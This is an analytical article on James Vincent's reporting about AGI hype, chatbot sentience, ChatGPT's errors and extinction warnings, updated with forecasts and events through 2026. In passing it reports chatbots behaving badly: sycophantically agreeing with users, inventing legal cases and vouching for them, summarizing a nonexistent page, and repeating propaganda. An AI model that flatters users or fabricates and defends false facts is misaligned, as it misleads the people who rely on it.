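# James Vincent's skepticism about AGI hype and existential-risk rhetoric

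## Who is James Vincent, and how did he write about AGI before ChatGPT?

James Vincent is a British journalist who covered artificial intelligence for The Verge, an American technology news site, until December 2023. Before that he was online science and technology editor at The Independent, a British newspaper. He probably joined The Verge in 2014 or 2015, since *Vincent departing The Verge after eight years* (Roush, 2023) says eight years in the headline and nine in the text. His author page at The Verge lists him as a former senior reporter, while Science Friday, an American radio program, introduces him as a former senior editor.

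He also wrote *Beyond Measure*, a history of measurement systems and their effect on people, which The New Yorker and The Economist chose as a book of the year. Since leaving The Verge, he has written for magazines. He toured factories that make humanoid robots for a Harper's feature, then discussed the hype around the robots on Science Friday.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a hypothetical AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, unlike a program that plays Go better than anyone alive but can do nothing else. Definitions vary, and some set the bar low. *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia-style article, summarizes one scheme that already counts ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", comparable to an unskilled human. ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict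 what comes next. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Hype means claims about a technology's powers or arrival date that go beyond the evidence. People use the word to dismiss three different claims: that a system can do more than it can, that it has a mind, and that it or its successors will soon be dangerous. But evidence against one is often not evidence against the others. A program may be very capable and feel nothing, and a machine with no inner life could still do terrible damage if it pursued the wrong goal well enough. A company can also oversell a weak product in a decade when the field moves faster than anyone expected.

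Before ChatGPT, Vincent gave his own opinions on the overselling of AI and on claims that machines have minds, but he mostly reported researchers' views on when AGI might arrive and what dangers it might pose.

### Sophia the robot

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot that had appeared on magazine covers and talk shows and given a speech to the United Nations. The next month Vincent interviewed Ben Goertzel, chief scientist at Sophia's maker, Hanson Robotics, for the Verge article *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017).

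Goertzel conceded that most of Sophia's conversation came from a simple decision tree, in which a given remark from the human triggers a given reply. Hanson Robotics combined this with face tracking, emotion recognition and neural networks that generated the robot's movements. Goertzel thought the combination was cutting-edge but would not call any of it AGI, and he found it "not ideal" that some people did. He also thought their mistake was useful. He expected AGI in five to ten years, so he considered people who believed it had already arrived less wrong than people who believed it never would. The attention also helped with funding, and he called the benefits of worldwide publicity for a startup "obvious."

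Vincent was fairer to the robot Sophia than some of its critics were. He found it engaging and "not a toy", though well short of the work at DeepMind or in university labs. He objected to the sales talk. David Hanson, the company's founder, had told the television host Jimmy Kimmel that Sophia was "basically alive". Vincent wrote that people could argue for a long time about what counts as alive, but that the statement was "grossly misleading". What Hanson's own chief scientist had just told Vincent about how Sophia worked supported that judgment.

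Near the end of the article, Vincent responded to Goertzel's speculation about rights for robots and about someone printing a batch of robot voters to swing an election. He allowed that such questions would be pressing if superintelligent AI were just around the corner. But biased algorithms were already helping to hand out prison sentences and states were already using AI for surveillance, and beside these the hypothetical problems seemed to him "indulgent sideshows". The passage concerns robot citizenship and voting and does not mention human extinction, though a reader could easily take it for his view of AI risk in general. Vincent also assumed, without arguing for it, that superintelligence was not near.

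In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called Sophia a puppet and accused its makers of deceiving people. The Verge's *Facebook’s head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* took LeCun's side. The writer is evidently Vincent, since he refers back to the Goertzel interview and counts himself ("including myself") among the journalists who had tried to correct the misleading picture of Sophia. He thought Goertzel's defense was clever because it made anyone who criticized Sophia look like an enemy of optimism. He argued that accuracy about AI mattered, especially since the technology was going to have a huge impact on people's lives.

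Vincent had little evidence that the act was fooling the public. He relied mainly on one Twitter user who wanted to know whether the robot or the company wrote its tweets. In November, Goertzel had made the stronger claim that half the public thought human-level AI was already here, but he gave no source.

### Startups without AI

In March 2019, a complaint similar to the one about Sophia arose about a whole industry, when the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures published a study of European AI startups with Barclays. The bank's upbeat announcement, *New research from MMC Ventures identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’* (2019), reported that one in twelve new European startups was an AI company, up from one in fifty in 2013.

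MMC had looked at some 2,830 companies labelled "AI startups" in 13 EU countries. The Verge highlighted a different figure, the 40 percent of these companies where MMC found no evidence that AI played a material part in the business. Startups that claimed to work in AI attracted 15 to 50 percent more funding than others.

The Verge did not accuse 40 percent of founders of lying. Third-party analytics sites had often applied the label, and MMC could not show how many firms had actively misled their customers. David Kelnar, who compiled the study, suspected that most of the firms knew how others classified them. With that much money attached to the label, they had little reason to complain. This is simple overselling, and it has no bearing on how far the technology could go.

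Vincent's other work from these years was not dismissive of AI. In August 2018, after OpenAI's bots lost to human players at the video game Dota 2, his headline called the defeat "still a win for artificial intelligence". Two days later he reported on a Google and Harvard project that used deep learning to predict earthquake aftershocks. In January of that year, he had reported that Google "fixed" a racist image-labeling algorithm by removing gorillas from its labels, which is the sort of present harm he had in mind when he wrote about sideshows.

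### The survey of 2018

Vincent's most direct treatment of AGI in this period was a news story, *This is when AI's top researchers think artificial general intelligence will be achieved* (November 27, 2018), which reported an informal survey by the writer Martin Ford. Ford had interviewed 23 prominent people in the field for his book *Architects of Intelligence*, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. He asked each to guess the year by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance that someone had built AGI.

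Five refused, despite what Ford called in his book his "best persuasive efforts". Of the 18 who answered, only two let him attach their names, and they gave the earliest and latest dates. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and a director of engineering at Google, guessed 2029, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company iRobot, guessed 2200. The average was 2099, but the question asked for the year when AGI would be as likely as not, which is a weaker claim than a predicted arrival date. Several of the group expected AGI much sooner than the average. The next guesses after Kurzweil's were 2036 and 2038, and Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* reported that a number of them thought AGI possible within twenty years.

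Vincent took the average to mean that AGI was "a comfortable distance away", though his readers might live to see it. Much of the rest of his story counts against the word "comfortable". He opened by warning that researchers agreed on little about timing. He also reported Ford's remark that earlier surveys had tended to predict AGI in about thirty years, which would have meant the late 2040s. Ford suspected that age had something to do with the difference, since several of his interviewees were in their seventies and had lived through the field's disappointments.

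The interviewees did not agree on how to reach AGI either. Some thought the basic tools already existed and only needed time and effort, but others thought several fundamental breakthroughs were missing. People who worked on deep learning, the method behind the boom, expected neural networks to carry the field forward, while those from other traditions wanted to add techniques such as symbolic logic. All of them named skills that the systems of 2018 lacked, such as applying knowledge from one domain to another.

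Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, declined to put a number on the breakthroughs and instead gave an example from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech, was annoyed by it, and conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Russell said that the prediction of "never" was wrong within about 16 hours. If that is the right comparison, we can learn very little from an average of 18 guesses about how much time is left.

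Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) covered the same book on the same day and put the field's disagreements in its headline. It reported that Brooks called Kurzweil's prediction of AGI by 2029 "Nonsense" and expected machines to be about as smart as a mouse by then. Vincent's headline was about when AGI would arrive. He left the disagreements until near the end, where he quoted Ford's complaint that people don't grasp "how much disagreement there is". He ended with the one thing Ford was sure of, that AI would be "very disruptive".

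Vincent took no side in his Verge story on how dangerous AI might be. He reported that Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, ranked AI above climate change as a threat to human existence. Bostrom worried about a machine "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want", not one that wakes up and resents its makers. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard professor known for her work on language processing, called the ethics of AGI mostly "a distraction" from problems with the systems already in use. Most of the interviewees were closer to Grosz's view and thought the existential threat extremely distant compared with economic disruption or automated warfare. Grosz's complaint is close to what Vincent had written about Sophia a year earlier, but he did not endorse it in this story.

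Brooks and Grosz gave different arguments for setting AGI's dangers aside, and the two have aged differently. Brooks wrote that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about its promises or threats, because it will arrive in a world nobody can yet predict. His argument depends on AGI being distant, while Grosz's mostly does not, since a biased system does damage whether AGI is ten years away or two hundred. Hers depends on attention being scarce, so that people who worry about the far future worry less about the present. She may be right about that, but she offered no evidence for it.

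### Where the forecasts stand now

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey in 2022.

By November 2026, some of the best-known AI forecasts had shortened to a year or two. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His forecast had not changed much, since he was already giving even odds for 2028 three years earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had changed its forecast more. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expected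 AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts answer different questions from Ford's. "Minimal AGI" sounds like a lower bar than the one his interviewees had in mind, and beating top experts at nearly everything is a higher one. Legg and the AI Futures Project also aren't a representative sample of the field. But differences in definition can't explain a gap of seventy years, and "a comfortable distance away" is the line in Vincent's early work that has held up worst. Goertzel's estimate of five to ten years, counted from 2017, ends in 2027, which is far closer to current forecasts than the average of Ford's eminent panel. Vincent was right that Goertzel's company was misleading people about Sophia, but that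 didn't make Goertzel wrong about the timetable, and Vincent never claimed it did.

### The events of 2022 and 2023

In 2018, AGI was a subject for long interviews with eminent people. It became ordinary news in the twelve months from summer 2022, and Vincent covered it for The Verge throughout.

- June 2022: Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. His grounds, as The Wire Science drily put it, were that "it told him so".
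- November 30, 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Early the next year Vincent passed on a New York Times report that the company had told its staff not to boast about the chatbot's success, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, feared that "too much hype" would bring a regulatory backlash or inflate expectations for later models.
- February 7, 2023: Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, running on an OpenAI model. Within days users were posting transcripts in which it insulted them or declared its love.
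- March 22, 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the pause letter, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Hassabis both signed it.

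## What did he object to in the response to chatbots in 2022 and 2023?

Vincent complained in a column for The Verge that some writers were treating chatbots as if they might have minds. In another, he complained that OpenAI was doing too little to warn users that ChatGPT makes things up.

### The AI mirror test

*Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing* (2023) applies a test of animal self-awareness to people. Vincent published it on February 17, ten days after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot. In the original test, psychologists put a mirror in front of an animal and watch whether it recognizes itself or treats the reflection as another animal.

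His argument starts with chatbots' training data, an enormous collection of human writing. The Verge column lists blogs, film reviews, forgotten poems and science fiction among its contents. A chatbot generates more writing of the same kind, which is why Vincent called it an autocomplete tool. The training data includes stories about superintelligent machines, so when a user steers the conversation toward that subject, the chatbot continues the story. The user recognizes the machine from fiction and concludes that one now exists.

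Chatbots also reflect the individual user. Microsoft said Bing's stranger conversations arose because the system tries to match the tone of the prompts. Vincent also cited research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that larger language models were more prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The researchers suggested this might be partly because the models had learned from sites like Reddit, where like-minded people talk to each other.

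*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) still cites that finding as early evidence that sycophancy can get worse with scale, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the behavior as pervasive in state-of-the-art models. The latter also summarizes experiments in which people who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their views, trusted those models more, and thought them less biased. But sycophancy is not evidence about whether a chatbot has a mind, since people flatter each other too. It also explains Bing's behavior poorly, because a program that only agreed with its users would not have insulted them. Vincent needs the science-fiction explanation for those transcripts.

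Vincent mainly criticized Kevin Roose of The New York Times and Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery. Both had said explicitly that the chatbot was not sentient, but Vincent thought the rest of what they wrote contradicted this, and he concluded that "they want to believe". The Times printed Roose's whole two-hour conversation under a headline about the chatbot revealing its feelings, which it later toned down. Thompson used female pronouns for the chatbot and warned readers that he was about to "sound crazy".

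Vincent is persuasive about the headline. But Roose had also described a foreboding that AI had passed some point of no return and would permanently change the world. That prediction about the technology's effects can be right even if the chatbot feels nothing. Vincent called such reactions "overblown", but by late 2026 Roose's foreboding looked like the better judgment.

The mistake Vincent described dates back at least to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that captivated people even though it could only repeat a few stock phrases. Researchers coined the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to attribute a mind to a program that imitates conversation. ELIZA's designer, Joseph Weizenbaum, had not expected such short exposures to cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". ELIZA is the best evidence in the column because nobody thinks it had a mind, so the feeling of talking to a mind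 is weak evidence that a chatbot has one.

Vincent thought the danger had grown because the programs were now far better mimics and their design encouraged the delusion. He quoted a line from the critical paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", that coherence "is in the eye of the beholder". He mentioned Blake Lemoine, who had claimed that LaMDA was sentient, a claim Google called "wholly unfounded". He also mentioned users of the companion app Replika, who were mourning that week because their chatbots could no longer do erotic and romantic roleplay. In August 2025, some users similarly likened OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model to losing a friend, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*.

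Near the end of the column, Vincent wrote that encouraging such illusions in a time of hype "benefits no one", including the people building the systems. He gave no argument for this claim, and his own earlier reporting is evidence against it. Goertzel had told him in 2017 that the publicity around Sophia had obvious benefits for a startup. Altman's reported fear that "too much hype" would backfire on OpenAI gives the claim some support. Vincent did not accuse AI companies in this column of profiting from the illusion.

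### Capability overhang

Vincent admitted that he had felt much the same pull in his own conversations with Bing as Roose and Thompson had in theirs, and he compared talking to a chatbot to playing a live-action role-playing game. He also reminded readers that he had already written about capability overhang, meaning abilities an AI system has that nobody has yet discovered.

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, Vincent published an article that opened with a friend who had used it to write an Excel macro. The friend had studied English, worked in higher education and had never formally learned to code. Vincent was astonished that the macro had saved him a few hours at work. The technology was not entirely new, since OpenAI had already been selling access to an earlier model, GPT-3, but now anyone could try it. Vincent thought that people across the internet would find things in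 a model that its developers had never thought to test for. He quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying, "Today's models are far more capable than we think". Vincent also expected hidden dangers, such as enough spam to ruin the web, and predicted that things would start changing "fast" in 2023.

About ten weeks before Vincent called chatbots autocomplete, he had argued that people were underestimating them, and later developments fit that earlier article better. The two positions are compatible, since a program can have undiscovered abilities without having feelings.

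### ChatGPT's warning label

Vincent had also been reporting on chatbots' errors from the start. In December 2022 he covered Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banning answers from ChatGPT. In a passage in Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*, he explained that the wrong answers were a problem because they looked right. He made this complaint at length in *OpenAI isn’t doing enough to make ChatGPT’s limitations clear*, published on May 30, 2023, the day the extinction statement came out.

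Vincent was responding to the case of Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who had asked ChatGPT for precedents to use in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. None of the cases it supplied existed. Schwartz was suspicious enough to check them, but he did so by asking ChatGPT, which said they were real. Halpern (2023) reported in The New Yorker that the court later imposed a $5,000 fine. Vincent also cited a Texas A&M professor who asked ChatGPT whether his students had used AI to write their essays, believed it when it said they all had, and threatened to fail the class. Another of his examples was a law professor who learned from a colleague that the chatbot had invented news stories accusing him of sexual misconduct.

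OpenAI's homepage warned that ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect information." Vincent objected that the same words would be more or less true of Wikipedia or the front page of The New York Times, so they didn't tell users how ChatGPT differed. He also doubted that a sentence or two could undo people's years-long habit of typing a question into a box and getting an answer. ChatGPT responded with a cheerful, confident paragraph rather than the links a search engine gives people to check.

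He also blamed Schwartz, and journalists who wrote about chatbots as if they had emotions and failed to stress how unreliable they were. Vincent had already connected these two problems in the mirror column, where he argued that treating a chatbot as even half sentient gives it "undeserved authority" over people's feelings and over the facts.

Vincent wanted modest changes from OpenAI. He thought ChatGPT should remind users to check the sources when they ask for factual citations, and should reply that it cannot judge when they ask whether AI wrote a text. On the morning he wrote the column, he pasted in part of it and ChatGPT labeled it AI-generated. He then asked for books about measurement, the subject of his own book, and got a good list of ten, but two of them did not exist. He still did not give up on chatbots as a way of looking things up. He expected research to make them more accurate,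 and he already found Bing's version slightly better because it tended to search the web and supply links.

Software developer Simon Willison agreed with Vincent the same day in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (Willison, 2023). He called a similar warning on ChatGPT's pages a "massive understatement", because the chatbot would also invent new details to defend its inventions. Vincent would have put warnings in the chatbot's own answers, but Willison had found that such warnings appeared inconsistently when he repeated a prompt. He proposed separate notices in a different visual style, without the word "I", so that nobody would mistake them for the model's words. In his mock-up, a request for legal cases brings up a notice that ChatGPT is very likely to invent some. He guessed that the system would need hundreds of these notices and another language model to decide when to show them.

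That July, Willison noticed that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had something similar. When he asked it to summarize a web page that did not exist, a notice appeared warning that Claude could not visit links, but Claude still wrote a summary below it.

### How often chatbots still state falsehoods

Willison had hoped that the Avianca story would deter other lawyers. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that hope naive. He was writing about legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number at an estimated 712, about 90 percent of them from 2025. By October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, according to the software vendor Vaquill. These cases show that some lawyers still don't check what chatbots produce, despite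 the public humiliation in the Avianca case and several years of warnings. The rising count doesn't show that chatbots have become less accurate, since far more people now use them.

Error rates depend heavily on what the testers ask. For the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, but many of these were problems with sourcing. They found major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 percent.

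NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, uses a harder test, asking chatbots about false claims already in circulation. In August 2025 chatbots repeated the claims 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero as they gained access to the live web. Vincent had thought that web search made Bing more trustworthy, but in this test it coincided with more false answers.

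The results for 2026 are better, though uneven. In July, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots with web access. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7 percent. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the relevant first-page links from search engines offered only false information in 18 of 120 searches, or 15 percent. On these questions, at least, search engines were riskier than chatbots, though Vincent had presented using them as the safer habit.

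But the same month, Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, also got misinformation from several models when it asked about false claims it had already written about.

Training is part of the cause. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites research suggesting that it encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain. Some developers have made progress on this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, lists a "hallucination rate" of only 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. A model that gets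 60 questions out of 100 right and has a rate of 4 percent gives a wrong answer to one or two of the remaining 40. The highest accuracy of any model on the test was 68 percent. Vincent's advice to check the sources still holds, though products now vary widely in how unreliable they are.

### "Autocomplete" in 2026

In the mirror column, Vincent claims that chatbots are autocomplete, that they are not sentient and that they are unreliable. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, people are sentient but often unreliable, and a pocket calculator is reliable but not sentient.

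Language models still work roughly as the word "autocomplete" suggests, producing text one small piece at a time and choosing each piece based on what came before. This sets no obvious limit on what they can do, because choosing the next line of a proof well may require working out the mathematics.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge said he guided the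 approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude had learned from centuries of human mathematics, but the conjecture was still unproven, so there was no human proof for it to reproduce.

The case also shows why reliability is a separate matter. A model can make many mistakes while writing a proof in Lean and still end up with a valid one, because the checker rejects every step that does not follow. Schwartz had no such checker, so he used ChatGPT as a substitute.

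Vincent called chatbots "undeniably good" at imitation and said they were improving. He never used "autocomplete" to deny that they were powerful. But in his last line he tells readers not to mistake "our own intelligence for a machine's", slipping from sentience, the column's subject, to intelligence. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against that line but hardly any against the rest of the column.

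Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks a system that completes sequences can't have feelings but could have almost any amount of power. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) calls AIs "sequence completion engines, internally hollow", which is close to Vincent's description. He also treats controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity as an immense challenge.

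### Certainty about sentience

Vincent wrote that we know "for certain" that Bing, ChatGPT and other language models are not sentient. He gives good reason to think that a chatbot would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any, so the talk is not evidence of feelings. But this does not prove that language models are not sentient. To be certain, Vincent would need an account of what sentience requires and a reason to think that language models lack it. In the column, he says only that imitating speech is not enough.

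AI companies now disagree about whether chatbots could be conscious. Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to shape Claude's values, calls questions about Claude's consciousness and moral status "deeply uncertain". In October 2026 the company banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, though The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) noted that the policy does not explicitly cite their welfare. Suleyman is as sure as Vincent was: "AIs are not conscious." He accuses Anthropic of in effect training Claude to believe that it may be conscious, and fears that such a system would be impossible to control. Anthropic and Suleyman's company both sell chatbots, so neither is neutral.

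The mirror argument is useful in this dispute. Goa (2026) reported in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20 percent. Claude learned from human writing about machine minds, and Anthropic also trains it on a document that treats the question as open. It would probably give a similar number whether or not it was conscious, so the number is very weak evidence. Kyle Fish, a researcher who works on the question at Anthropic, had given an estimate of 15 percent in 2025, but the mirror argument does not apply to his estimate because it is a person's guess.

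Suleyman came closest to Vincent's view a year before his own flat denial. In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming*, Suleyman (2025) called debates over whether AI can truly be conscious a distraction and said the near-term problem was the illusion of consciousness. Vincent worried that people would trust a program because it seems to be someone, and that harm also does not depend on whether AI is conscious.

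## How did he treat warnings of extinction, and do such warnings serve AI companies?

Vincent covered the two big public warnings of 2023, the pause letter and the extinction statement, as news stories for The Verge. In both, he mostly reported other people's views and added a few sentences of his own opinion. He did not join other critics in accusing the signatories of promoting AI. The most influential of those critics are associated with the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which he had quoted in his mirror column.

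### The pause letter

The pause letter asked labs to halt for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. This was much less than a ban on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

In *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause* (March 2023), Vincent mostly quoted the letter and listed its signatories, warning that pranksters had reportedly added names, including Sam Altman's. Near the end, he gave his own view that the letter was "unlikely to have any effect on the current climate in AI research", because companies such as Google and Microsoft were rushing out products and often sidelining the safety concerns they had once professed. But he saw it as a sign of growing opposition to this "ship it now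 and fix it later" approach, which he thought might reach legislators.

Vincent was right that the labs would carry on. Six months after the letter calling for a pause, The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed it and no pause had followed. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" among companies and said he had never expected it to stop them. Elon Musk, its most famous signatory, said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to a pause (Mollman, 2023). Vincent's prediction was not bold, since two of the letter's best-known backers shared it.

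His guess about politics was riskier and has also held up. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

### "Unfalsifiable" and "interminable"

In April 2023 Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time". Vincent argued in The Verge's *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* (2023) that this meant little, because OpenAI was still extending GPT-4, for example by connecting it to the internet, and nobody fully understood GPT-4 yet. He blamed the confusion on a "fallacy of version numbers", the belief that a higher number means a definite improvement, which phone makers encourage in their customers.

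He then turned to people who predicted superintelligence within years. He wrote that many claims about superintelligence were "essentially unfalsifiable", so even well-informed commentators fell back on vague, rising graphs of "progress" against "time". He added that this was "not to dismiss fears about AI safety", since the systems were improving rapidly and "not fully under our control". He wanted people to argue about what AI could demonstrably do and how that might change.

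Vincent was criticizing bad arguments for a conclusion, and he left the conclusion itself open. The word "unfalsifiable" is only partly fair. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 can be checked in 2028, but it is much harder to test whether people could control such a system, because nobody can run the full experiment before building one. The rising lines were also a better guide than he allowed. Someone who had naively extended them in 2023 would have been less surprised by the AI of late 2026 than someone who had dismissed them.

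Vincent's story on the extinction statement, *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’* (May 2023), contains even less of his own opinion. He explained that the Center for AI Safety had kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign. He sounded weary of the debate but didn't rebut the warning. He called the debate's broad outline familiar "but the details often interminable", because they rest on hypothetical scenarios in which AI improves rapidly and stops functioning safely.

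Vincent reported other people's arguments on both sides. Some experts pointed to the rapid improvement of language models and feared that sufficiently advanced systems might become impossible to control. Skeptics asked why anyone should expect AI to match every other human accomplishment soon when it still could not drive after years of effort and billions in investment. Vincent added, in his own voice, that fully self-driving cars were "still far from a reality".

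The skeptics' argument was weak because it assumed machines must first master whatever people find easy. Programs could already beat the best human players at chess and Go, which most people find much harder to master than driving.

Vincent ended the story with current harms that both sides acknowledge: mass surveillance, faulty "predictive policing" and misinformation. He had made a similar move in 2017, when he called robot citizenship a sideshow, but this time he did not call the distant danger a distraction.

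### Where he did see commercial motives

Vincent's *AI is entering an era of corporate control* (The Verge, April 2023), published the week after the pause letter, covered the AI Index, an annual report that Stanford University compiles with several AI companies. Industry had produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, while academia had produced three. The main reason was cost. OpenAI spent roughly $50,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and Google's PaLM cost an estimated $8 million three years later.

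Vincent wrote that "many experts" worried business incentives would lead companies to rush out products and neglect safety, and that this was one reason they wanted a pause. The Index's count of AI incidents had risen 26-fold between 2012 and 2021, but he pointed out that more use would bring more incidents anyway, so the count alone did not prove that companies were careless. He thought Microsoft's and Google's cuts to their safety and ethics teams were better evidence.

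In a Verge feature that a blog reposted as *Google Has Ruined Its Reputation With AI Researchers. Is the Damage Irreparable?*, Vincent (2021) described the most notorious of those cases, Google's loss of both leaders of its Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after arguing with managers over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She said Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, her co-lead and co-author, who had searched her own email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

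Vincent concluded that Google had damaged its reputation "badly, perhaps irreversibly". He did not think the paper was very provocative, since it gathered existing criticisms and cited 128 earlier publications. The accusation of censorship came mainly from the people he interviewed. Hadas Kress-Gazit, a Cornell roboticist who boycotted a Google workshop, expected the company's research to contain "the truth but not the whole truth". Vincent asked whether the government should look more closely at Google's tools if Google could not be trusted to do so itself.

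In these articles, commercial pressure leads companies to rush and to silence critics, but Vincent did not suggest that it leads them to warn of extinction. He has also discussed motives in interviews, but those of companies making humanoid robots. On Science Friday in December 2025, he said they show off their best footage to attract investors. Marx (2026), in *What's Driving the Push for Humanoid Robots*, also talked to him about why companies want such machines.

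### The theory that doom is good for business

The "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and a fourth author published in 2021, describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language without reference to meaning. MIT Technology Review (2020) summarized the four main risks the paper describes. Training is expensive and bad for the environment. The training data is too large for anyone to check, so models absorb the abuse and bias in it. Researchers who chase ever larger models neglect other approaches. Text that reads as if somebody meant it easily fools people. According to the London Review of Books' *Stochastic Parrots*, the paper argues that the dominant approach to AI is "fundamentally broken".

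The paper makes no argument about extinction warnings, but it gave later critics the premise that these programs only imitate language. If so, a warning that they might wipe out humanity greatly exaggerates their abilities and makes the companies that sell them look more impressive.

Gebru and her co-authors answered the pause letter through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she founded after leaving Google. In a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. DAIR circulated the reply again on the day of the extinction statement, which DAIR engineer Dylan Baker called "self-serving hype disguised as raising the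 alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were in effect shouting "hold me back!", although he also told Popular Science that most of them meant well.

Bender, a linguist, and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They call artificial intelligence itself "a con", a label sellers use when they stand to profit from people believing that a technology resembles humans. *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, a review of the book, cites a front-page headline about the "Risk of Extinction" as an example of journalists credulously repeating industry claims.

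Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the sales pitch for AI back to the 1950s, when a few researchers needed an attractive name for a grant proposal. She describes AI as, among other things, a parlor trick and a way to centralize power. She doesn't discuss extinction warnings directly, but she draws on Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that the pursuit of AGI grew out of ideologies in which present suffering counts for little compared with a far future full of simulated people.

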